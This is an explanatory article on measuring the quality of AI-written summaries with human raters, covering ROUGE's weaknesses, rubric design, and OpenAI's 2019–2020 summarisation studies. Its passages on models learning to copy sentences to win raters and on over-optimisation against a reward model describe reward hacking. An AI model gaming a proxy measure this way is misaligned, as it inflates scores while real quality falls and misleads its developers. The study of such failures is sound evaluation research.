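# How to measure the quality of AI-written summaries and other open-ended answers with human raters

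## Why a good summary is hard to measure

Summaries are hard to measure because they have no answer key. Ten competent people would summarise the same report in ten different ways, and several of the ten might be equally good. A short program can mark thousands of sums or pieces of code, because a sum has one correct result and code either passes its tests or fails them. Summaries can't be marked this way, so companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on human evaluation, which means asking people to judge the answers. They also use it for letters, explanations, advice and much else.

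*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses Q(x, y) for the true quality of an output y produced from an input x. On a maths problem, a program can compute Q by comparing y with the known result. On a summary, Q is hidden. People can often tell a good summary from a bad one, but no program can compute Q. Social scientists have faced this problem for decades. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating AI systems to measuring ideology or democracy. Nobody can observe these directly, people dispute what they mean, and there are no agreed scores to check a new measurement against. Researchers first have to decide what they mean by the word, then infer the thing from what they can observe.

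### One notice, two summaries

An invented example shows where the trouble starts. A library's notice contains eight facts:

1. Riverside Library closes for repairs,
2. from 3 March;
3. it is expected to reopen on 14 April,
4. subject to inspection;
5. loans due during the closure are extended to 21 April;
6. reserved books can be collected from the Hill Street branch;
7. the children's reading hour is cancelled;
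8. the repairs cost £240,000.

Someone asks a language model to summarise the notice in at most three bullet points and 40 words, and gets two candidates. Summary A is a single paragraph of 52 words:

> Riverside Library will close for roof repairs from 3 March and reopen on 14 April. Loans due during the closure are extended to 21 April, and reserved books can be collected from the Hill Street branch. The children's reading hour is cancelled while the building is shut. The repairs will cost £240,000.

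Summary B has 29 words:

> - Riverside Library closes for repairs from 3 March.
> - It is expected to reopen on 14 April, subject to inspection.
> - Loans due during the closure are extended to 21 April.

Neither summary is clearly better. A covers more of the facts and omits only the inspection, but it presents an expected reopening as definite, so a strict judge might not give it credit for fact 3. It also runs twelve words over the limit, has no bullets, and includes the word "roof", which is not in the notice. The repairs may well be to the roof, but someone reading only the summary can't tell that the model added the word. B keeps to the requested length and format and adds nothing, but it omits the last three facts despite being eleven words under the limit.

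How useful each summary is depends largely on who is reading. A parent learns from B that the building is shut, but not whether the reading hour has stopped or moved elsewhere. Anyone waiting for a reserved book needs to know about the Hill Street branch, which only A mentions. Someone planning a long bus ride to the library on 14 April is better off with B, because A doesn't say that the date might slip. A local reporter looking into council spending needs the £240,000 figure, and might then print the claim about the roof as well. A is too long for a display panel with three short lines.

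The same thing happens with summaries that matter more, such as a summary of a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) use this example in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*. Whether the summary is easy to understand depends on which of the two will read it, so a single definition of "comprehensible" won't work for both. They advise anyone setting up an evaluation to start by asking what information the readers want and what they may decide after reading.

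### What ROUGE counts

One cheap way to make up for the missing answer key is to have a person write a summary of the source, called the reference summary, and have a program score other summaries by their resemblance to it. The best-known program of this kind is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). Its simplest score is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the machine's summary. Other forms count shared pairs of neighbouring words, or find the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

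Counting the words a summary shares with a reference summary is a poor way to judge whether the two mean the same thing. Suppose a librarian writes the twelve-word reference "Riverside Library is expected to reopen on 14 April, subject to inspection". A version that changes 14 to 21 shares eleven of the twelve words and nine of the eleven pairs of neighbouring words, but gets the date wrong by a week. "Provided inspectors approve the work, the building should open again on 14 April" is correct but shares only three words and two pairs.

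Dai and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ernst and colleagues replaced every person's name in a set of summaries with a different name from the source. Scores based on a reference summary did not detect the errors, although the same scores had correlated well with human ratings of accuracy on a standard test set. Dai and colleagues explain that human ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so a score can correlate with the accuracy ratings without detecting inaccuracy.

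*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found that ROUGE scores contradicted human readers' preferences. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three people picked the best and worst of three machine summaries. By majority vote, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, had the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. BRIO, an older type of system that learns to imitate reference summaries, had the worst summary for 56% of the BBC articles. Yet on a standard collection of BBC articles, BRIO scored 41.0 on the longest-shared-sequence form of ROUGE, and GPT-3 scored 20.6. These scores come from different articles than the human ratings, because the recent articles lacked suitable reference summaries, but the choice of articles is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

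Part of the problem is the human-written reference summaries used for scoring. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) checked the references in existing datasets fact by fact against the conversations they summarise. The references did worse than the summaries from even the weakest small model in the study. A model can therefore score lower for including key facts that a reference leaves out. Copying from the source can also raise a summary's score without making it clearer. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), graduate students rated summaries of patents, and the systems that copied whole sentences got high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity.

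ROUGE did rank older systems correctly when their scores differed by five or ten points. But according to Dai and colleagues, the typical improvement reported on one popular news dataset was half a point. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) estimates that for gaps as small as those common in practice, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement is near zero. ROUGE is still used, however. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Evaluation best practices*, warns against relying solely on generic academic scores, yet its worked example on summaries sets a minimum ROUGE score alongside a coherence score. The guide rates human judgement as the highest in quality, but slow and expensive.

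### Raters, criteria and rubrics

A rater, called a labeler or annotator in some studies, is a person who judges answers. Without guidance, a rater comparing the two library summaries has to settle all the questions about readers and limits, and the next rater may settle them differently. Writing the questions down addresses this problem. A criterion is one stated property of an answer that a rater is asked to judge, such as "gives the date on which the library closes". A rubric is the full set of criteria for a task, with instructions for scoring each.

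The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives one overall verdict, such as a mark out of ten for Summary A. With an analytic rubric, the rater marks several qualities separately. For summaries, these usually include completeness (how much of the important content is there) and accuracy (whether the source supports what the summary says). They can also include format (length, layout and structure) when the request specifies it, as it does here. With an atomic rubric, the rater answers a set of small yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues regard the holistic kind as a forerunner of rubrics proper, because a single mark doesn't show the rater's reasons.

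With yes-or-no criteria the arithmetic is simple. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight w and a result c, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and compute

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_kc_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

A summary of the library notice could be scored on three criteria: it mentions the cancelled reading hour, the notice supports everything in it, and it has at most three bullets and 40 words. Summary A meets only the first, and summary B meets only the other two. With equal weights, A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3. If the reading hour has a weight of 3, as a parent might choose, and the other criteria each have a weight of 1, the same summaries score 3/5 and 2/5, so A scores higher. The formula also covers ordinary marking, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, because a maths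 problem with an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer".

Rubrics are written in ordinary language, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) stresses that ambiguities in the wording carry through to the scores. In the patent study, for example, Nguyen and colleagues told their human raters that a summary is accurate if every statement in it follows from the source. But they asked a model grader, a language model that applies a rubric in place of a person, whether the summary contains "the same information as the original document". Summary B is perfectly accurate under the first wording but could lose marks under the second for leaving out Hill Street, which is a matter of completeness rather than accuracy.

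### Consistent scores and valid scores

If five raters score Summary A by counting its words, all five will get 52, and they will get 52 again next month. Their scores are perfectly consistent but almost useless for judging whether the summary is good.

In measurement, reliability means consistency. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to reporting evaluations of AI systems that people work with, lists several forms of reliability, including getting the same results at different times and from different versions of a test. With human raters, the usual check is agreement, which is how often different people give the same judgement, sometimes corrected for chance. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats coverage as one part of validity, meaning whether an evaluation covers the whole quality or only the portion that is easy to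 measure. Raters could agree closely on a count of the facts included, but that count would put A ahead of B and miss both the invented roof and the broken word limit.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) divides measurement errors into random and systematic. A tired rater who overlooks "subject to inspection" in one summary but not in the next adds random error, and averaging over more raters reduces it. If the rubric has no criterion for unsupported claims, every rater who follows it will ignore the unsupported claim about the roof. That error is systematic, so adding raters doesn't reduce it.

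Poor consistency harms validity, because a score that depends mostly on the rater can't measure much about the answer. But disagreement is not always a fault to remove. In the news study by Goyal and colleagues, all three raters chose GPT-3's summary as best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and the runner-up on each news source got at least one vote for best on more than 60%. The researchers deliberately gave raters no definition of quality and asked them to go by what they would like to see while browsing the web. The raters' written reasons suggest that they wanted different things from a summary. A rubric could have made them agree, but someone would first have had to decide whose preferences should count.

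Wallach and colleagues argue that this decision belongs in a debate about the concept, which readers and other affected people can join, and that it should come before the technical work of writing instructions for raters. They add that a rubric that is valid for one use may not be valid for another. One that serves parents well may be wrong for reporters, so its makers have to justify it again for each new use.

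### Reporting quality and training for it

A language model is first trained to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped. Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that behaves as its developers want. In reinforcement learning, one method of post-training, the model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks sums, a rubric, or a reward model, which is a second model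 that learns from people's choices between answers and, according to the book's publisher, Manning, turns those preferences into a single score.

Raters' judgements can therefore be used to report how good a model's summaries are, or to train the model to write different ones. OpenAI did both with summaries in 2020. A measure has to meet different requirements for each use. If a report relies on the count of facts, a model that writes like Summary A gets a misleadingly high score, but anyone who reads a few of its summaries can notice the problem. If the count is the reward, training pushes the model towards writing like Summary A. Lambert calls the reward signal in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what people want, and the training procedure has no other information about what they want.

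A measure can influence training even when it isn't part of the reward. In *Lecture 12* of a 2026 course on the subject, Lambert tells students that developers use scores on standard tests to choose the mix of training data and the version of a model to release. A team that builds twenty versions of a summariser and releases the one with the highest fact count has selected for summaries like Summary A, even if no version was rewarded for its fact count.

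## A complete example: how OpenAI had summaries rated in 2020

OpenAI's 2020 study grew out of an earlier attempt that had gone wrong. In that attempt, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

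### The model that learned to copy

Raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI read a text and four machine summaries of it, then picked the best summary. Under their instructions, which were a few lines long, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that was not in the text. The researchers added about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. They trained the model on 60,000 of the raters' choices.

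Raters preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written reference for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98% of those in its news summaries, whole from the source. It did choose what to copy, and usually skipped a post's opening greeting. Even so, raters slightly preferred simply using the first three sentences of the source, which beat the trained model on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

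The advantage of copying is that a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind of text and found that the copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A version trained to imitate reference summaries wrote in its own words and was accurate in only 8 and 19. The raters were told to penalise inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying, so training reinforced copying as the safest way to be accurate.

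That doesn't explain why copied text beat the references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The agreement figures for Reddit posts fit this explanation. Two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater only 38%, where guessing would give 25%. The raters seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the 38% figure has a margin of error of five points either way.

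The researchers collected ratings while training ran, about half an hour after the model wrote each summary. They often discovered only after training had finished that the quality of the ratings had dropped.

### Preparing the raters

Several of the same people tried again the next year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected ratings in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them. They also stopped training on news, because copying an article's first three sentences works so well as a summary. They used Reddit posts instead, which are harder to summarise by copying. Reddit writers often add a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and the team used these summaries as references. From about three million posts, they kept 123,169 whose references had between 24 and 48 tokens (words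 or pieces of words), which is very roughly 18 to 36 words. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. Their working definition of quality was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. The group grew to about 80 contractors, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's article about the study. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had less to gain from shortcuts.

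New raters started with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

In OpenAI's study, raters read the summaries before the post and wrote down what each one seemed to say. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they exposed ambiguities that a rater who already knew the post might miss. For example, someone who has read the library notice in the previous section will take "loans extended to 21 April" to mean loans due during the closure, but someone who hasn't may think that every loan is extended.

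The rater then read the post and judged which of the two summaries was better (a pairwise comparison), using a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. In 2019 the team had tried scores out of ten, but these drifted as the model changed. The instructions listed six things to consider, with the more important ones first: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no fixed rule for weighing one against another, which raters were meant to learn through practice and feedback. They also defined accuracy poorly, as whether the summary contains "the same information as the longer post". This mixes accuracy with completeness, as the model grader's question in the patent study did.

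After the training, between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show raters where they had differed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher by video call. OpenAI dismissed the raters who performed worst.

The team also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standards that raters apply. Most batches included comparisons between references and summaries from a model that had learned only by imitating references. A change in how often raters favoured one side would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed about constant. This check would not have detected a change that affected both sides equally.

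### Four criteria on a seven-point scale

Comparisons show which summary raters prefer but not why. To find out, the researchers had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. They used an anchored scale, a numerical scale on which some scores are described in words. The study's word for completeness is "coverage". In condensed form, the descriptions were:

| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
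|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing wording make it a bit hard to understand | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Completely wrong, invented, or the opposite of the post | At least one substantial claim that the post lacks or contradicts | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant to the post | Lacks at least one important fact needed to understand the situation | Has all the important facts needed to understand the situation |
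| Overall quality | Terrible | Acceptable, with a lot of room for improvement | Excellent |

An extra rule for accuracy capped the score at 5 if a summary said anything, however small, that the post did not mention or that contradicted the post. Under this rule the word "roof" would limit Summary A of the library notice to 5. A rater who considered the invented roof a substantial claim would have to go down to 4, and the instructions left that decision to the rater. Raters evidently had trouble with the score of 6, because the researchers referred those who were confused to a list of frequently asked questions.

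In one published example, a Reddit user forgot to give her boss the schedule from her other job and got no shifts that week. In the title of her post, she wrote that she had screwed up with her boss and asked what to do. As a summary, the title scored 7 for accuracy and 7 for coherence, but 3 for completeness and 2 overall. In another example, a young man wondered whether the girl he was dating saw it as a relationship. The reference summary described their feelings as "obviously" mutual, which the post does not support. It scored 4 for accuracy, 7 for completeness and 6 overall.

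In both cases the overall score was close to the completeness score and far from the accuracy score. In the full results, models with higher completeness scores also had higher overall scores. This may partly reflect how the models differed. For example, they all scored high on coherence, so coherence could explain little of the difference in their overall scores. But a team that read only the overall scores would have learned mostly about completeness.

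### How often the raters agreed

Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of pairwise comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Guessing would give 50%. In 2019, raters had agreed with researchers much less than researchers agreed with each other, and that gap had now closed. The margins of error for the two figures overlap, so the higher one doesn't show that raters understood the task better than the researchers did.

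Agreement between raters and researchers varied widely around these averages. It was about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, in which the same trained model had written both summaries, and about 85% for the best raters on the easiest pairs. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so discussion could settle much of the ordinary disagreement, although one researcher may sometimes have simply given way.

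Taking the majority choice of three raters also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% for a single rater to 77% on the same comparisons. OpenAI still collected only one judgement for most pairs, because it wanted as many pairs as possible for training. Discarding the judgements that raters were less sure of made the training data less useful, and excluding the raters with poorer agreement did not help.

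One of the hard cases came from a forum on wedding planning. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 was about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She was afraid she would break down in tears and offend her, and she was having trouble organising her bridal party. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party could get things done. The other said only that she thought she would turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

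The first summary covers more of the post but is inaccurate, because she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The researchers judged the second entirely accurate, but it misses most of what the post is about. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair by hand from ten that had split the raters, to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and completeness. More rater training might not have produced a unanimous vote, because the instructions do not specify how much added completeness justifies a small inaccuracy.

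The researchers also returned to the 2019 disagreement over news summaries. The new raters, too, preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on the seven-point scale, partly because the three sentences were 50% longer. This time the researchers read a sample of 143 judgements and looked closely at the 20 in which the first three sentences had won by three points or more. Thirteen of those references omitted a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable, so the 2019 raters may have been less mistaken about news than the researchers thought. On Reddit posts, the suspicion that the 2019 raters were mistaken still looks right, since the better-trained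 raters scored simple copying poorly there.

### From comparisons to a reward

The finished dataset had 64,832 comparisons. That is a lot of human work, but in reinforcement learning the model wrote a million summaries, and each needed a score. So the team trained a reward model to predict what raters would choose. They took a model that had already learned to imitate references, and added an output that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. If a rater preferred summary y₁ to summary y₀, the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to make small, was

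$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers y₁. With equal scores the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If y₁ scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the reward model to raise r for y₁ and lower it for y₀.

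The loss depends only on which summary won, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. If all seven votes on the wedding post were in the data, the average loss would be lowest when the scores differed by log(4/3), or about 0.29, which means a 57% chance that the first summary wins. With only one vote, the reward model can only learn from similar comparisons that the choice was close.

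Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarising model to raise this reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the imitation model it started from. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from that starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages the model to keep trying varied summaries, and it keeps them similar to those that raters have judged, because the reward model's scores for very different text may be unreliable.

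The reward model was a good stand-in for one rater. On pairs of summaries from a small imitation model, the larger reward model agreed with a rater 71% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 69% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person, the reward model scored the original higher in about 97% of cases. Doubling the number of comparisons used to train the model raised its accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

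### What the training achieved

The team trained summarising models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and the larger model's about 70% of the time. They preferred those of an imitation model ten times the size of the smaller one only 43% of the time.

On the seven-point scale, raters gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger model's summaries, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from an imitation model of the same size. The trained models improved on every criterion, especially completeness. Copying did not return, as about 46% of the neighbouring word pairs in the larger model's summaries matched a sequence in the post, slightly fewer than the 49% for the imitation model.

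The references are easy to beat, however, because Reddit users wrote them quickly at the end of their own posts. OpenAI notes that beating them probably does not amount to human-level summarising. The researchers also could not afford to pay people to spend as many hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate as they spent comparing summaries, so the study can't show that comparisons were the better use of the raters' time. A follow-up by many of the same people, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), used the same raters to write and to compare summaries of passages from novels. Writing and comparing were about equally effective at first, but after 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, further comparisons improved the model much more than further writing. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect.

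Length complicates the results of the 2020 study. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models responded by writing summaries about as long as the limit allowed. To estimate how much of the improvement was due to length, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the comparisons, which can be written as

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = q_1 - q_2 + c \, \log \frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

where p is the probability that a rater prefers a summary from model 1 to one from model 2, q₁ and q₂ are the strengths of the two models, L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the summaries, and c is the effect of length. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and what remains is an estimate of the preference between summaries of the same length. On this estimate, preference for the larger model over the references fell from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the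 imitation model of the same size.

It's hard to say whether that third should count, because a longer summary can hold more facts, and some readers would want them. The correction removes the benefit of those facts as well as any preference for length itself. Wu and colleagues instead instructed raters to treat each summary's length as a budget and judge which budget was better used. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

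The reward model also favored longer summaries even more than the raters did. The researchers had raters edit summaries to improve them, then asked other raters to compare each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, raters preferred the edited version 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, raters preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

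### When a higher reward meant a worse summary

A reward model learns from a limited range of summaries, so its scores may stop being useful once training moves the summariser outside that range. To see how soon this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker penalty β than the last. Weakening the penalty let training change the summariser more to increase its reward. Raters then compared the summaries with the references.

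Summaries improved at first as the reward rose, but then the raters' preference for them levelled off and fell. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. This is called over-optimisation, which means training against a measure until the score rises while real quality falls. The best summaries had roughly the same reward as the top 1% of references, which suggests that the reward model was a fair guide to quality up to about the level of the best examples it was trained on.

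The researchers measured how far each summariser had moved from its starting point by the average of the logarithm in the penalty. This distance was 14 for the larger of the two final models. Samples from a summariser with a distance of 250 are barely English. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Another summary used "stubbornly postponees" for a landlord who had not mended a fridge, and many end with a garbled plea for help. The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

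The pleas may come from the data, where most posts ask for advice and so do most good summaries of them. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller of the two final reward models scored the version with the pointless question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time.

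ROUGE, the word-matching score, was a much worse target than the reward model. To compare them, the team used a method called best-of-N, in which the imitation model writes N summaries of a post and the one with the highest score is kept. They tried values of N up to 2,048. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and at a substantially lower level than when they selected by the reward model.

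ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries got better. It agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs from the imitation models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the larger trained model, which is no better than chance. On those pairs, the reward model agreed with raters 62% of the time. The trained models even had slightly lower ROUGE scores on Reddit posts than the imitation models did, so a team that relied on ROUGE would have concluded that training with human ratings had made the summaries slightly worse.

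Developers have since applied the method far beyond summaries. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two main sources of feedback for post-training when no program can check the answers. Language models can now write the rubrics too. *Rubricon* (2026) used model-written rubrics to compute the reward for a model that answers health questions.

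## Turning a vague idea of a good answer into criteria

People rarely know all their criteria until they start judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine people who use language models at work a tool for writing criteria and grading a model's outputs. They needed criteria before they could grade, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Even those who began by grading some outputs kept changing their criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging real outputs. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers likewise compared many summaries themselves before drafting instructions for raters.

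### The drafting procedure

The first step is to identify who will read the summary and what they will use it for. For example, the library in the first section might want to email short summaries of its notices to borrowers. They need to know when their loans are due and where to collect reserved books, but most don't need to know the cost of the repairs.

The criteria also depend on who suggests them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, interviewed specialists and ordinary users in nutrition and maths teaching, and had five language models write criteria for the same tasks. The specialists wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions, often as soon as they read the prompt. The ordinary users cared more about presentation and whether they could use the answer. The models mostly wrote low-level checks that an answer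 followed the prompt. A team that consults only one of these groups will probably miss criteria that the others would provide.

The next step is to collect real outputs, both good and bad, preferably from several models, because criteria based on one model's outputs may cover only that model's faults. Szymanski and colleagues found that criteria from specialists, ordinary users and models became more alike once all three had been shown an output, because the criteria then described features of that output. Specialists also reacted to errors, and ordinary users to gaps, but the models did neither. The researchers warn that model-written criteria can therefore be fitted to a flawed answer. One safeguard is to ask people what they want before they see any outputs, and to keep that list alongside the later one.

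Several people then judge the outputs and write down why. For the library, a useful reason would be "A promises that the library will reopen on 14 April", not just "I prefer B". *Think Together and Work Better* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2024) had four specialists in journalism and linguistics explain their reasoning aloud over video calls. For each of four qualities, such as coherence, they read four news articles with summaries that had already been scored, and said why they thought each summary had got its score. The study found that thinking aloud produced a wider range of relevant points to check.

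The next step is to group reasons that describe the same fault. "A promises a date" and "A doesn't warn that the date may change" belong together, while "the notice never mentions a roof" describes a different fault. Chu and colleagues used a language model to sort the specialists' points, together with points from four language models, under at most five themes for each quality. It also dropped vague and repeated points and wrote yes-or-no questions for each theme. The specialists' points were more useful for judging coherence and fluency, and the models' points for judging accuracy and the choice of content. Checklists based on both worked best.

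The final criteria should not overlap. If one criterion requires the reopening date and another requires all the important dates, a summary that leaves out 14 April loses credit twice for one omission.

Each criterion should be a question with one answer, and "yes" should always be the good answer. In a set of criteria written by members of the public, one item with a negative rating reads "Do not mention Senegal, or mention another country". Anyone applying it has to work out that an answer loses credit for failing to mention Senegal.

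The last step is to try the questions on outputs that nobody used in the drafting, have two people answer them separately, and revise. When participants in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) revised their criteria, some made them more specific and others made them broader. For example, "mentions the Hill Street branch" would need broadening before it could be used on next month's notice, and "has practical information" is too broad for any notice.

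*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that summarise medical evidence, uses a more formal review. Physicians mark each draft criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". If several take part, they work separately and settle their differences in writing. The author then freezes the rubric and scores the answers again, because scores from two versions of a rubric are not comparable. The physicians had not finished when the paper appeared in November 2026, so the effect of this review was not yet known.

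### Four tests of a criterion

A usable criterion measures one thing, and raters can judge it from the material provided. It separates good outputs from bad ones, and different raters interpret it the same way. For example, "Is the summary clear and complete?" meets none of these four requirements.

A question that asks whether a summary is "clear and complete" asks two things, so a rater has no good answer for a summary that is clear but leaves out half the source text. Such questions are common. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 165 papers and found fifty questions that combined two to four qualities. It cites evidence that such questions make ratings vary more, because raters weight the parts differently.

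Raters need different materials to judge different criteria. They need the source to judge whether a summary is complete, but as OpenAI found in 2020, they may miss ambiguities in the summary once they have read the source. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) sorts criteria by what a judgement requires: the output alone, the output and its source, a reference text, or something outside the system, such as a user trying to complete a task.

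The question also does little to distinguish between summaries, because most competent ones are fairly clear and complete. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that, besides collecting criteria from outputs, one must compare outputs with different scores to find which features set them apart. A criterion that nearly every output meets, such as telling someone with chest pain to seek emergency care, can still be worth keeping if failing it would be serious.

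Finally, two raters with different readers in mind will disagree about what "complete" means. The library can avoid this by listing the facts that borrowers need and asking about each one. To repair "clear", it can go back to the reasons its judges wrote down. Suppose one judge complained that "loans are extended to 21 April" doesn't specify which loans. That complaint becomes a question that raters answer before they see the notice. Here are four of the resulting questions, with the answers for the two summaries in the first section:

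| Question | What the rater sees | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you tell which loans have a new due date? | Summary only | Yes | Yes |
| Does it say that the library closes from 3 March? | Summary and notice | Yes | Yes |
| Does it tell readers that the reopening date may change? | Summary and notice | No | Yes |
| Does it say where to collect reserved books? | Summary and notice | Yes | No |

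Each summary gets three yeses out of four, and the library can now see what each one lacks. Both A and B pass the first two questions, so those are worth keeping only if other summaries fail them. None of the four questions catches the invented roof, so the library also needs a question about accuracy.

Belz and colleagues break down a similar phrase, "cover the main selling points", as a company's requirement for summaries of holiday accommodation. It could mean that a summary includes all the most important selling points, leaves out facts that are not selling points, such as a long journey to the city centre, or expresses the points clearly. The developers of a real system of this kind did not test separately whether their summaries left out the unattractive facts.

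### One name, several meanings

Two teams can also use the same name for different criteria. Howcroft and colleagues surveyed papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conferences on computer-generated language, and found 478 evaluations of single qualities. The papers used 204 names for these qualities, but the researchers identified only 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, including good grammar, readability, resemblance to human writing and various mixtures of these. More than half of the papers defined none of their criteria.

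Belz and colleagues compare three papers that measured fluency. One gave no real definition, another defined fluency as being grammatical and well formed, and the third required correct grammar and logic. "The library is closing so that more people can visit it during the repairs" is fluent by the second paper's definition but not by the third's. A survey of chatbot research, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), found that nearly half of the uses of "fluency" referred to grammar or naturalness.

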